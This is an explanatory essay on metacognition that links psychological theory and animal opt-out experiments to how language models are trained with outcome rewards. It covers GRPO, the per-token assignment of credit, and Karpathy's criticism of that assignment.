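# Metacognition in Artificial Agents and Reinforcement Learning

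## Metacognition and reinforcement learning: the basic ideas

Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to regulate it. Suppose a student has to count the squares of every size on a chessboard and starts by listing them one at a time. Partway through, she notices that she can no longer tell which squares she has counted and that the list is far from complete. She switches to counting by size, which gives 64 squares one cell wide, 49 two cells wide, 36 three cells wide, and so on down to the single square that is the whole board, for a total of 204. She used metacognition when she thought about her listing rather than the squares themselves, and changed her method as a result.

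Researchers in artificial intelligence want to know whether a machine can do this, and in particular whether it can learn to through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Language models trained this way often write out part of a solution, remark that something looks wrong and start again. This outwardly resembles what the student did. It might be the same kind of process, or a habit of writing such remarks that happens to go along with better answers. People debate this in terms that come from psychology and are older than language models.

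### Flavell's definition and the model of Nelson and Narens

The American developmental psychologist John Flavell named metacognition in the 1970s. In 1976 he described it as a person's knowledge about their own cognitive processes and anything related to them. His everyday examples included noticing that one is having more trouble learning A than B, and thinking that one should double-check C before accepting it as fact.

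Flavell also distinguished metacognitive knowledge from metacognitive experiences, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a paper about how to evaluate AI agents, draws on this distinction. Metacognitive knowledge is what a person knows about herself as a thinker, for example that she loses count easily. A metacognitive experience arises during a task, like the sense of having just lost count. The distinction matters for machines because they can acquire metacognitive knowledge without monitoring anything. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) remark that metacognitive knowledge could count as a special case of knowledge about the world. For example, a language model can learn from its training text that language models make mistakes in long multiplications, much as it learns the capital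 of Peru.

Much of the later work uses a structure from *Metamemory* (1990) by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, psychologists who studied how people learn and remember. They split cognition into two levels. The object level does the task, such as memorising vocabulary or counting squares, and the meta level keeps a model of how the object level is doing. Through monitoring, information flows up from the object level and updates that model. Through control, information flows down and the meta level starts, continues or ends the object level's actions. Nelson and Narens compare the pair to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking.

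Nelson and Narens hold that the meta level needs a model of the object level because, as the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970, a system cannot steer a changing process towards a goal state without a model of that process. The relation is also asymmetric, since the object level has no model of the meta level. Two department heads who discuss each other's departments exchange information, but neither is the meta level of the other.

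A student preparing for an exam illustrates the loop. She first decides how well she wants to know each item, which Nelson and Narens call her norm of study. After studying an item, she judges how well she knows it. If her judgement reaches the norm, she stops. Otherwise she spends more time on the item, perhaps switching to another learning method she knows, and judges again. Her decisions depend on comparing a target with an estimate, and the estimate may be wrong. Nelson and Narens see people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds, but think that even a distorted reading can serve as an input that changes behaviour.

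Because the two flows are separate, one can exist without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it, and liken it to a time traveller who may not affect history. Control can also exist without monitoring. If the chessboard student had followed a rule to abandon every method after ten minutes, she would have dropped her list on schedule without judging it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, is organised around the idea that a system may monitor without controlling, control by a blanket policy that ignores whether its answers are right, or link the two. An observer who sees only that the student changed course cannot tell whether she followed the ten-minute rule or judged her method, and the same difficulty arises with machines.

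### Accuracy, uncertainty and talk about thinking

Being good at a task is different from knowing how well one is doing at it. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe two kinds of judgement that psychologists call type 1 and type 2. A type 1 judgement is about the world, such as whether a light flashed on the left or the right. A type 2 judgement is about whether one's own answer was correct. *HMeta-d*, a paper on the statistics of measuring metacognition, illustrates the difference with blindsight, a condition that sometimes follows damage to the primary visual cortex. A patient may locate objects in the blind part of the visual field reasonably often, yet have no insight into whether any particular answer was right. Conversely, a weak student might get only four questions in ten right but know exactly which four. The two abilities are not fully independent, because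 someone who guesses on every question gets some right by luck and, as Fleming and Lau point out, no amount of introspection could identify which ones.

Metacognition is also distinct from uncertainty about the world, though the two are easy to confuse because both are expressed as probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 50 per cent chance of rain is describing the weather. If she suspects that she misread the pressure chart, she is describing her own reasoning, and she could have the same suspicion after forecasting a 95 per cent chance. *Confidence and certainty* (Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs, 2016) proposes reserving the word "confidence" for the probability that a decision is correct and using "certainty" for all the other probabilities that a brain encodes about what it senses or thinks.

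Text about thinking causes the most trouble with language models because they produce so much of it. People have written many passages in which someone hesitates, doubts a step or admits a mistake. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that a system trained on a large share of human writing, and trained to give plausible and pleasing replies, can assemble convincing introspection from other people's. Its words about its own state would then carry no information about that state. Metacognition does not require words, however. Psychologists study it in animals by giving them a perceptual or memory task and letting them decline the trials on which they are unsure, and Ackerman adapts this approach to test language models.

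Self-reports can still be useful despite these problems. Nelson and Narens had to rely on them, so they treated each report as behaviour that needs explaining. They wanted psychologists to study introspection as someone might study a telescope, to find out where it is accurate and where it distorts, rather than take what it shows at face value as an early astronomer did.

### What the word means for language models

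Researchers who study language models use the term "metacognition" less carefully. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition and note that many papers apply the word to any procedure in which a model comments on its output and revises it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*.

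Three definitions give an idea of the spread.

- Moran (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, means the capacity to assess one's own capabilities without exercising them.
- Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, mean the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance, and give most of their attention to confidence.
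- Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, mean the ability of a system to model its own computations and to use that model to improve the computations that follow.

These definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. Suppose a model is asked whether it could solve a certain equation, and it solves the equation before replying that it could. This is not metacognition by Moran's definition, because the model had to use the ability in order to judge it. It fits Steyvers and Peters' definition, because the model has evaluated its own performance. Under Johnson and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether the assessment changed anything afterwards. Steyvers and Peters also give two different definitions in the same paper, one in the abstract that leaves out regulation and one at the start of the introduction that includes it.

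Researchers also disagree about whether to define metacognition by what a system does or by how it is built. Burnell and colleagues define every ability they cover by what a system can accomplish, and deliberately leave the mechanism open. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* requires a layer above the agent's working loop, with a monitor that observes progress and a controller that steps in when the monitor signals a problem. A single network that behaved exactly as if it had such a layer might meet Burnell and colleagues' definition but not the stricter one in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*.

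Nelson and Narens's version, monitoring together with its use in control, is probably the most useful of these for studying agents because it gives researchers two things to look for. Van Duijn and colleagues turn it into three questions about any reported finding: what exactly the model monitors, how researchers know that it does, and whether the model uses the result to guide its next steps.

### Learning from reward

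Reinforcement learning is learning from the consequences of one's actions. Burnell and colleagues use the term interchangeably with operant conditioning, psychologists' name for learning through reward and punishment. In AI, the learner is an agent, which van Duijn and colleagues define as something that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt its policy.

A program that learns chess illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick a move in any given position. Today that rule is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Each move is an action, and each complete game is a rollout. The reward is a score given only at the end of the game, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. During training, the program plays many games, adjusts the network to make the kinds of moves that led to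 wins more likely, and plays again with the updated policy.

Many such programs also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent will eventually collect from its current position. If the program, playing as it currently plays, would win three times in ten from a certain position, the value of that position is 0.3. The value depends on the policy as well as the board, since a stronger player would win more often from the same position. A sharp fall in value in the middle of a game is rather like the student's realisation that her list was going nowhere, but the value is an estimate of the prospects from a position, and it is harder to say whether such an estimate is ever a judgement about the agent's own thinking.

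### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model's first stage of training, pretraining, uses no rewards. The network processes an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody marks statements as true or false. The network learns grammar, facts and styles of argument to the extent that they help it predict text. It also learns to predict passages in which a writer notices a mistake and goes back to fix it, so a pretrained model can already write "wait, that can't be right" in a suitable place.

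A language model also produces probabilities all the time, but these are mostly forecasts of which word will follow, and several words may be equally good. When the next token is the whole answer, as when a model has to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability it gives that letter can also serve as a measure of confidence. Steyvers and Peters describe researchers using it this way.

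Developers usually train the pretrained model further on examples of good replies and on people's preferences between replies, so that it follows instructions. They then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests that the finished code must pass. In the terms used for the chess program, the language model is the policy and each token it writes is an action. A rollout runs from the problem to the final answer and normally includes a reasoning trace, the text that the model writes for itself before it answers. An automatic checker compares the answer with the correct one, or runs the tests, and returns an outcome reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model makes many attempts, and the training procedure makes the tokens of the more successful ones more likely. In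 the simplest form of this training, the reasoning trace is not graded. Some versions also learn a value function alongside the model.

A model can control its own work through its reasoning trace. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a theoretical account of how people get better at metacognition, distinguishes mental actions, which operate on one's own cognition, from actions directed at the world. A model acts on the world when it opens a web page or runs a program. Writing that it will try a different method can be a mental action, because the sentence becomes part of the text from which the model produces everything afterwards and can change the course of its reasoning. But the model may also write the sentence and carry on as before.

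The checker receives only the answer, so it cannot distinguish these cases. A model that noticed its own errors would earn more reward only if noticing them led to more correct answers. A model that double-checked everything out of habit might earn the same reward without noticing any errors. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) summarises the Nelson and Narens framework as one in which meta-level judgements guide the decision to persist, revise, stop or put in more effort. For an agent trained with reward, this leaves two questions. Does anything in the training build a monitor, which must meet stricter conditions than tending to agree with success? If so, does anything in the training make the agent use it?

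## Whether reward learning alone can pass a test of self-monitoring

An agent whose confidence rises and falls with its success may be monitoring itself, or it may have learned which tasks usually go badly. Psychologists have long faced this problem with animals, and their main tool is the opt-out test. An animal judges a stimulus, such as whether a tone is high or low. It earns food if it is right and usually has to wait if it is wrong. It can also decline to judge and move on. The experimenters vary the difficulty and record which trials the animal declines.

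An animal passes the test if it declines more often as the judgement gets harder and is more accurate on trials it accepts than on trials where it cannot decline. An animal that declined at random would show neither result.

### A dolphin and some monkeys

J. David Smith and colleagues gave a bottlenosed dolphin a test of this kind in 1995. The dolphin pressed one paddle if it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another if the tone was lower. A third response let it escape to an easier trial. It mostly escaped when the tone was so close to 2,100 hertz that it had trouble telling the difference. People who took the test behaved almost identically. The dolphin also hesitated and wavered between the paddles on the hard tones.

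The dolphin had just heard the tone when it chose, so it might only have learned that certain tones led to bad outcomes. In 2001 Robert Hampton published an experiment on two rhesus monkeys that made this explanation harder to defend. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then decided whether to take a memory test that had not yet appeared. The test showed four pictures, and touching the one it had seen earlier earned a peanut. Declining the test earned an ordinary food pellet, which the monkeys liked less but were sure to get. On a third of the trials, the monkeys had no choice and had to take the test.

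Both monkeys scored better on tests they had chosen than on compulsory ones. They declined more often after longer waits, and also when Hampton occasionally left out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember. The monkeys could have used the length of the wait to predict forgetting, but that would not explain why they did better on chosen tests than on compulsory ones after equally long waits.

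In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006) asked whether rhesus macaques that had learned to bet on their own answers in perceptual tasks could carry that skill over to another task. A monkey might touch the longest of several lines and then, before finding out whether it was right, choose between two bets. According to Ferrigno and colleagues (2019), a high bet wins three tokens after a right answer and loses three after a wrong one, while a low bet wins one token either way, and the monkey receives food once it has collected enough tokens. If the monkey is right with probability *p*, a high bet earns 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 tokens on average. This is more than one token when *p* is above two thirds, so a monkey that wants food should bet high only when it is fairly likely to be right.

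Kornell and colleagues then gave the monkeys a new perceptual task and a memory task, in which they had to pick out a picture they had seen a moment earlier. The monkeys' bets tracked their accuracy in both tasks immediately, without further training in how to bet. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

### How a record of past payoffs produces the same behaviour

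The main objection to these studies is that an animal could pass by learning from reward in the ordinary way. Suppose a right answer gives a reward of +1, a wrong answer −1 and declining +0.2. An agent that is right with probability *p* receives *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average when it answers. Declining is better when 2*p* − 1 < 0.2, or *p* < 0.6.

| Tone | Chance of a right answer | Average payoff for answering | Payoff for declining | Better choice |
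|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Answer |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| Hard | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Decline |

A learner can find this rule without calculating *p*. For each tone, it keeps one running average of the reward for answering and another for declining. After each trial, it moves the relevant average a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. If its average for answering a hard tone is 0.3 and it then gets one wrong, the average falls to 0.3 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.3) = 0.17. This is below the 0.2 it gets for declining, so it declines the next time it hears that tone. It still needs to answer occasionally, or the average would never recover from a run of bad luck.

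This learner represents tones and payoffs but not its own uncertainty. It avoids the hard tone the way a rat avoids a lever that gives shocks. An observer who had watched enough trials could calculate the same averages and decline the same tones.

The learner described so far accounts for why an animal declines hard stimuli, but not for why it is more accurate on a given stimulus when it chooses to answer than when it has to. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti offered an explanation in 2009 with a model in which perception is noisy, so the same tone sounds slightly different from trial to trial. Suppose the task is to say whether a tone is above or below a boundary, the tone is 10 hertz below it, and the listener's errors have a standard deviation of 20 hertz. A listener that must always answer will be right on 69 per cent of trials. If it has learned to decline whatever sounds within 10 hertz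 of the boundary, it will answer on 66 per cent of trials and be right on 76 per cent of those. Its accuracy improves because it attaches payoffs to how the tone sounds on each trial, rather than to the tone itself.

Smith's group tried to rule out explanations like this by breaking the link between responses and rewards. In one experiment, which Englund and Beran describe in *Studies of Primate Metacognition*, monkeys classified boxes of pixels as dense or sparse but got no feedback until the end of a block of trials, when all the rewards and pauses arrived out of order. A monkey that answered correctly, answered incorrectly, declined a trial and then answered correctly again received two food pellets in a row and then one pause, so it could not easily tell which answer had earned which result. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*,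 combined delayed and rearranged feedback with a transfer to new tasks, and both monkeys and people still declined the hardest trials.

In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, Le Pelley (2012) simulated a simple reinforcement learning model that reproduced the main findings of Couchman and colleagues with no component that monitored its own decisions. Generalisation between similar stimuli can explain this. Suppose a learner has received immediate feedback on clearly dense and clearly sparse boxes, and then sees one halfway between. Answering "dense" has earned +1 for dense boxes and −1 for sparse ones, so generalising from both gives an expected reward of about zero for the middle box. The same is true of answering "sparse". Declining earns 0.2, so the learner will decline the middle box even if it has never received feedback on one.

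With scrambled feedback, monkeys sometimes declined densities they were good at classifying and accepted others they were bad at. Englund and Beran think these errors are further evidence against a payoff learner, because they could not happen if the animals were following each stimulus's history of reward. The argument is weaker than it looks, because scrambled feedback would also give a payoff learner the wrong average rewards, so it too would decline the wrong stimuli.

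Le Pelley's simulation shows that the opt-out pattern, even with delayed feedback, isn't enough to establish that an animal monitors itself, though it doesn't show that monkeys learn the way the model does.

### What transfer and private information add

Kornell and colleagues' result is harder for a payoff learner to reproduce. It can't use average payoffs for lines of various lengths to bet on a set of photographs, and generalisation doesn't obviously help, since a forgotten photograph doesn't look like a pair of nearly equal lines. If the monkeys' betting carried over to the photographs at once, they were probably relying on something the two tasks had in common.

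One cue the monkeys could have used in both tasks is their own hesitation. If slow answers had often lost tokens in the line task, a monkey could learn to bet low after a slow answer and apply the same rule to photographs. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* discusses why such behaviour is hard to classify. An animal can feel itself waver, which is private, but anyone watching can also see it. A monkey that bets according to its hesitation has learned a rule that works across tasks, but it may be treating its own movements like any external cue.

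*From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) sets out rules that Hampton later proposed for excluding such cases. Four concern the structure of the test. There must be a main task that experimenters can score, performance on it must vary, the animal must have a second response that regulates the first, and using that response must improve the animal's results. Three more exclude other mechanisms. The animal must not choose the second response merely because it finds the available answers unattractive, and the choice must not depend on a cue in the surroundings or on the animal's own visible behaviour, such as a delay in responding. In Hampton's 2001 experiment, the monkeys chose before the test pictures appeared, so their choice could not depend on hesitation at the test.

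Another way to exclude learned payoffs is to let each animal make only one decision. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* reports such an experiment with 120 monkeys. A person appeared to hide food in an apparatus with one or two tubes. Monkeys that had seen where the food went tended to search the right place, while those whose view had been blocked tended to look first into a central spot from which they could check both tubes. They could not have learned this from rewards in the experiment. But they had spent their lives looking for food, and may have already learned that looking around helps when they haven't seen where something went.

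Proust gives particular weight to a study of rats by Adam Kepecs and colleagues. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours and indicated which was stronger. A reward for a correct choice came several seconds later, and meanwhile a rat could give up and start a new trial. The rats sometimes chose correctly and sometimes incorrectly on the same mixture, and their willingness to wait differed between the two cases. About 20 per cent of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, predicted whether the choice had been correct. A learner that stored only one average reward per mixture could not distinguish correct choices from incorrect ones in this way, because it would have the same expectation after every choice about that mixture.

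This is strong evidence that the animals used information from the particular trial. It does not exclude the noisy version of the payoff learner, which ties its average payoffs to how the mixture smelled to the rat on that trial. But this version changes the explanation, because the learner now uses information that only the rat has. Whether such a learner is monitoring its own thinking or just the smell depends partly on what monitoring means.

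### Carruthers and Proust on what the animals are doing

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks the animals are reasoning about the world. In *Monitoring without metacognition*, Carruthers (2004) objected that Smith and colleagues had allowed only two options, that animals respond by association or that they monitor their uncertainty. An animal might instead think and decide flexibly without thinking about its own thinking. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, develop this idea as an account of risk. In their account, a monkey faced with two nearly equal lines imagines choosing each one, expects a boring pause, and finds that less pleasant than moving on. The monkey responds to the likely results of its actions, and its attitude is "first-order", meaning about the world rather than its own mind.

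Carruthers and Williams accept that such decisions sit above simpler processes and control them, but they think metacognition must also be *about* those processes. Attention controls perception, for example, but few people would call attention metacognition. They apply the same distinction to Hampton's experiment. In their account, the monkey takes the test if it still has the picture in mind, because the test then looks promising, and otherwise the sure reward looks better. They write that the task requires the monkey "to have a memory, not to monitor its memory".

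Capuchin monkeys provide some support for the risk account. In early studies, capuchins rarely used the opt-out response, which some researchers took as a sign that they lacked metacognition. When experimenters made them choose among six items rather than two, they started to opt out adaptively. A blind guess is right half the time with two items but only one time in six with six items, so on the payoffs used above, the amount it earns on average falls from 0 to about −0.67. A capuchin that tolerates risk well therefore has much more reason to opt out of the harder version. As Carruthers and Williams point out, this makes it doubtful that the earlier failures showed an inability to monitor.

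The philosopher Proust thinks that Carruthers requires too much for metacognition. On her account, animals have *procedural* metacognition, which lets them monitor and control a cognitive activity without concepts of mental states such as knowledge or memory. The monitoring relies on features of the processing itself, such as how quickly an answer comes or how many alternatives become active. An animal gradually learns which of these features accompany success, and its brain compares the success it expected with what happened. The animal experiences the result as a feeling of confidence or difficulty, which it can act on.

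Learning by reward is therefore part of Proust's explanation, but what matters to her is what the learning attaches value to. The learner in the table associates a tone with food. In procedural metacognition, the animal also learns how well ease of processing predicts a correct answer, and combines that prediction with what it stands to gain or lose.

Evidence on stakes fits this division but doesn't require it. In an experiment described by Proust and by Englund and Beran, monkeys collected a token for each correct classification and lost all of them after a mistake. Before answering, a monkey could exchange its tokens for food, but this caused a pause. If it has *n* tokens and is right with probability *p*, cashing in first saves it *n*(1 − *p*) tokens on average. With *p* at 0.6, that is 0.4 tokens when it holds one and 1.6 when it holds four. The monkeys cashed in over a wider range of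 difficult stimuli when they had more tokens to lose. Proust, like Englund and Beran, takes them to have combined confidence with the stakes, but an animal that appraised only the risk would do the same.

The transfer data seem at first to be a better test of the two accounts. Proust's account predicts transfer directly, because an answer can come easily or with difficulty whether the task involves lines or photographs. Carruthers's account also predicts it, provided that monkeys can appraise the risk of an unfamiliar task. To do this they need some graded sense of how likely they are to succeed, and that sense cannot come from the task's own history of payoffs. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, which Carruthers co-authored, suggest that it comes from the pleasant feeling produced by tasks that go smoothly. People in a good mood take more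 risks, so a high bet looks attractive after an easy answer.

This is very close to Proust's mechanism, since in both accounts ease of processing produces a feeling that guides the bet. The accounts differ on whether the feeling monitors anything. Nicholson and colleagues distinguish ease of processing from awareness of that ease, and hold that only the awareness would be metacognitive. Langland-Hassan makes the general point in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* that whether opting out requires metacognition depends on what one thinks metacognition requires.

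Ferrigno and colleagues at the University of Rochester confirmed that monkeys' bets are affected by how easy pictures are to see. When the researchers increased the contrast of pictures in a memory task, the monkeys made more high bets but were no more likely to be right. Like people's confidence, theirs evidently often follows ease, which tends to go with success but didn't in this case. The result is consistent with either self-monitoring or reward learning alone.

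Nicholson and colleagues tried to separate the accounts by giving people both the monkeys' betting task and a task in which they explicitly reported their confidence. When adults had to think about other people's mental states at the same time, their confidence reports became less accurate, but their bets did not. In another experiment, 25 autistic children and adolescents gave less accurate reports than 25 non-autistic participants, but bet no worse. Carruthers has long argued that people know their own minds by using the same ability they use to understand others, and these results suggest that betting does not need that ability.

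The experiments undermine the inference that a monkey that bets well thinks about itself as people do, but they do not show that betting involves no monitoring. Proust also expects performance on the two tasks to differ, because she holds that procedural metacognition and explicit judgements about oneself are separate abilities. She cites young children who look longer at a "confident" face after a right answer even though their explicit reports of confidence are unreliable. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that there could be two separate capacities, but see little reason to believe it.

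Carruthers also worries that Proust's definition would make nearly everything metacognitive, since the systems that control movement also predict their own results and correct them. Proust replies that those systems work automatically, whereas metacognition serves activities such as remembering or finding something out, and produces feelings that the animal may follow or ignore. This answers the objection about movement, but it relies on conscious feelings. Researchers cannot easily check for these in a monkey, and they have even less idea how to look for them in a machine. Carruthers has since moved closer to Proust's view, accepting that animals may represent how much mental effort they are using without having any model of a mind.

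Most researchers who study animals now think that simple association doesn't fully explain how animals pass these tests. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, while the evidence on capuchins remains unclear. Hampton (2019) concludes that some metacognition in monkeys appears to rest on introspection of private states. That conclusion depends on many experiments that rule out different explanations, and Subias and colleagues stress that no single method rules out all of them.

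### The opt-out test with artificial agents

In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) gave the test to deep reinforcement learning agents, whose policies are neural networks, and to vision language models, which take images as well as text. The systems had to learn to tell apart two stimuli that were more or less similar. They received a reward for right answers and a punishment for wrong ones, and they could decline to choose. The researchers measured how often each system declined and how this changed with similarity, and found "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their own uncertainty.

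Even a clear success would have been hard to interpret. The similarity of two stimuli is a property of the stimuli, and the table above shows how an agent can learn to decline similar pairs from average payoffs alone. The argument against metacognition in monkeys therefore applies with more force to deep reinforcement learning agents, because they learn all their behavior through reward, whereas in monkeys reward learning is a possible explanation that researchers have to exclude.

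The weak result suggests that reward need not produce even the outward pattern of self-monitoring. With the payoffs used earlier, an untrained agent that guesses between two stimuli is right half the time and earns 0 on average, while declining earns 0.2. The agent may therefore learn to decline every trial before it has learned to tell the stimuli apart, and then it will get no more practice. Hampton's compulsory trials would prevent this in an animal or an agent. A failed opt-out test can thus reflect the order in which an agent learned things, as well as an inability to monitor itself. Ackerman's version of the test for language models raises some of the same questions of interpretation.

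### Four conditions for a monitor

The animal studies suggest four conditions that an agent's signal should meet before it counts as monitoring. None of these conditions requires a concept of a mental state.

- **The signal concerns the agent's own processing.** The payoff learner's average for a hard tone concerns the tone. A signal about processing should change when the processing changes and the task stays the same, for instance when a memory fades. Carruthers would want the agent to represent that processing as well as respond to it. The weaker version is more useful for machines, because researchers can disturb a network's processing while giving it the same problem, and see whether the signal responds.
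- **It contains information that an outsider could not infer from the task.** An observer who knows how hard each tone is can predict most of the dolphin's mistakes. The same observer could not tell which of a rat's choices about a single mixture of odours were wrong, but the rat's waiting time gave some indication. To check this in an AI system, researchers can ask whether its confidence predicts its errors better than a forecast from the problem alone. An outsider who is also allowed to watch the agent hesitate is harder to beat.
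- **It changes what the agent does.** Hampton's monkeys turned down tests that they would often have failed. A correlation between confidence and action is not sufficient, because a hard problem may lower an agent's confidence and make it stop without the one causing the other. The better test is to alter the signal and see whether the agent's choices change.
- **It carries over to new tasks.** Kornell and colleagues' monkeys bet sensibly on remembered pictures after learning to bet on perceptual judgements. An agent that needs a new set of rewards to learn when to doubt itself in each new task may only be learning which problems are hard. The new task should also look unlike the old one, since Le Pelley's model can cope with stimuli that resemble those it has already met.

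The learner in the table clearly meets only the condition about action. If noise is added to its perception, it also meets the condition about private information, even though it learns in the same way. Passing one condition is therefore little evidence that an agent meets the others, and researchers still have to test an agent that opts out at the right moments on unfamiliar tasks and with its processing disturbed.

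## What an agent learns when only its final answer is rewarded

The payoff learner in the opt-out tests kept a running average for each tone. A language model can't do this for its reasoning traces, because it almost never writes the same long trace twice. Training changes the network instead, and relies on it to treat similar situations alike.

### The policy gradient and GRPO

The basic rule for these changes is the policy gradient, which Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, write roughly as follows:

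π′ = π + α × average of [*r*(*x*, *y*) × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)]

Here π is the policy before the update and π′ is the policy after it. *x* is the problem, *y* is everything the model writes in one attempt, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *y* when given *x*. The gradient, ∇ log π(*y* | *x*), is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. *r* is the outcome reward, and α is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. The average runs over many problems and attempts.

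Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum with one term per token, and *r* multiplies every term equally, whether or not that token helped.

With rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong answer has no effect on training, and a right answer counts as much on an easy problem as on a hard one. Developers therefore usually replace the reward with the advantage, which is the difference between the reward and the model's expected reward. Some train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a method that needs less computation, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and the average reward of those attempts replaces the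 critic's estimate.

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to increase:

*J* = average over attempts *i* of [(1/|*o*ᵢ|) × Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ)]

- *A*ᵢ is the advantage of attempt *i*: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the attempt gets this same value.
- ρᵢₜ is the probability that the current policy gives to token *t*, divided by the probability it had under the policy that wrote the attempt. It starts at 1 and drifts as training makes several small updates on the same attempts.
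- The clip function limits that drift. If ε is 0.2, a token in a good attempt gets no further push once it has become 20 per cent more likely. Taking the minimum ensures that the limit doesn't block a correction when an update has gone the wrong way.
- |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in the attempt. Dividing by it gives long and short attempts the same total weight.

Many versions also subtract a penalty, called the KL term, when the policy moves too far from a reference model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* omits it, though the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as part of the standard implementation.

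### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

Suppose that in one of the correct attempts, the model spends 2,000 tokens on a substitution that doesn't help, then abandons it and finds another method that works. Each of those 2,000 tokens gets +1.73, the same as the tokens in which it found the working method. Similarly, if a wrong attempt contains eleven sound steps and one sign error, training discourages all twelve steps equally.

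If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. An attempt that came within one step of a solution has no more influence than one that was nonsense from the first line. Yang and colleagues found that every attempt failed in more than 80 per cent of groups at the start of training on a set of Olympiad-level problems.

### Karpathy's criticism

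Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called reinforcement learning "terrible" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He imagined a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, three of which reach the correct answer. Training raises the probability of every token in those three attempts, including tokens that belong to wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute or more of work produces a single number, which training spreads over the whole attempt.

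Karpathy said that a person would never make hundreds of attempts at a problem. After finding a solution, they would work out which parts had gone well and which hadn't. He thought that current language models had no equivalent of this review, although he had seen a few papers that tried to add one.

A reward for the final answer alone does carry little information. If an agent is right three times in a hundred, each result carries about 0.19 bits on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The attempt behind that result can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on this problem, reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used an average of about 23,000 tokens per attempt on a demanding American mathematics competition.

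Karpathy still thought reinforcement learning was better than earlier methods, which mostly imitated people, because a model trained by reward can discover solutions that no person would have thought of. But he complained that the process lacks a step in which the learner judges its own reasoning and learns from that judgement. The student at the chessboard could have taken that step after finding 204, by asking why she had wasted time on her list.

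### The statistical reply

A mistake in one correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73, but the model probably makes the same mistake in other attempts too. If it appears in one correct attempt and five wrong ones, and all attempts are equally long, its total weight is 1.732 − 5 × 0.577 = −1.15, so training discourages it.

| Step | Correct attempts containing it | Wrong attempts containing it | Total weight |
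|---|---|---|---|
| Sound opening that every attempt shares | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| The key idea | 2 | 1 | +2.89 |
| Wrong turn that occurs once, in a lucky attempt | 1 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Wrong turn that usually ends in failure | 1 | 5 | −1.15 |
| Sound step in an unlucky set of attempts | 1 | 4 | −0.58 |

The total is negative whenever attempts that contain the step succeed less often than the group as a whole. In Karpathy's example, where three attempts in a hundred succeed, training will discourage a wrong turn that appears in one correct attempt only if it also appears in at least 33 wrong ones. Training can discourage a mistake without identifying it, as long as the mistake lowers the chance of success and there are enough attempts for this to show.

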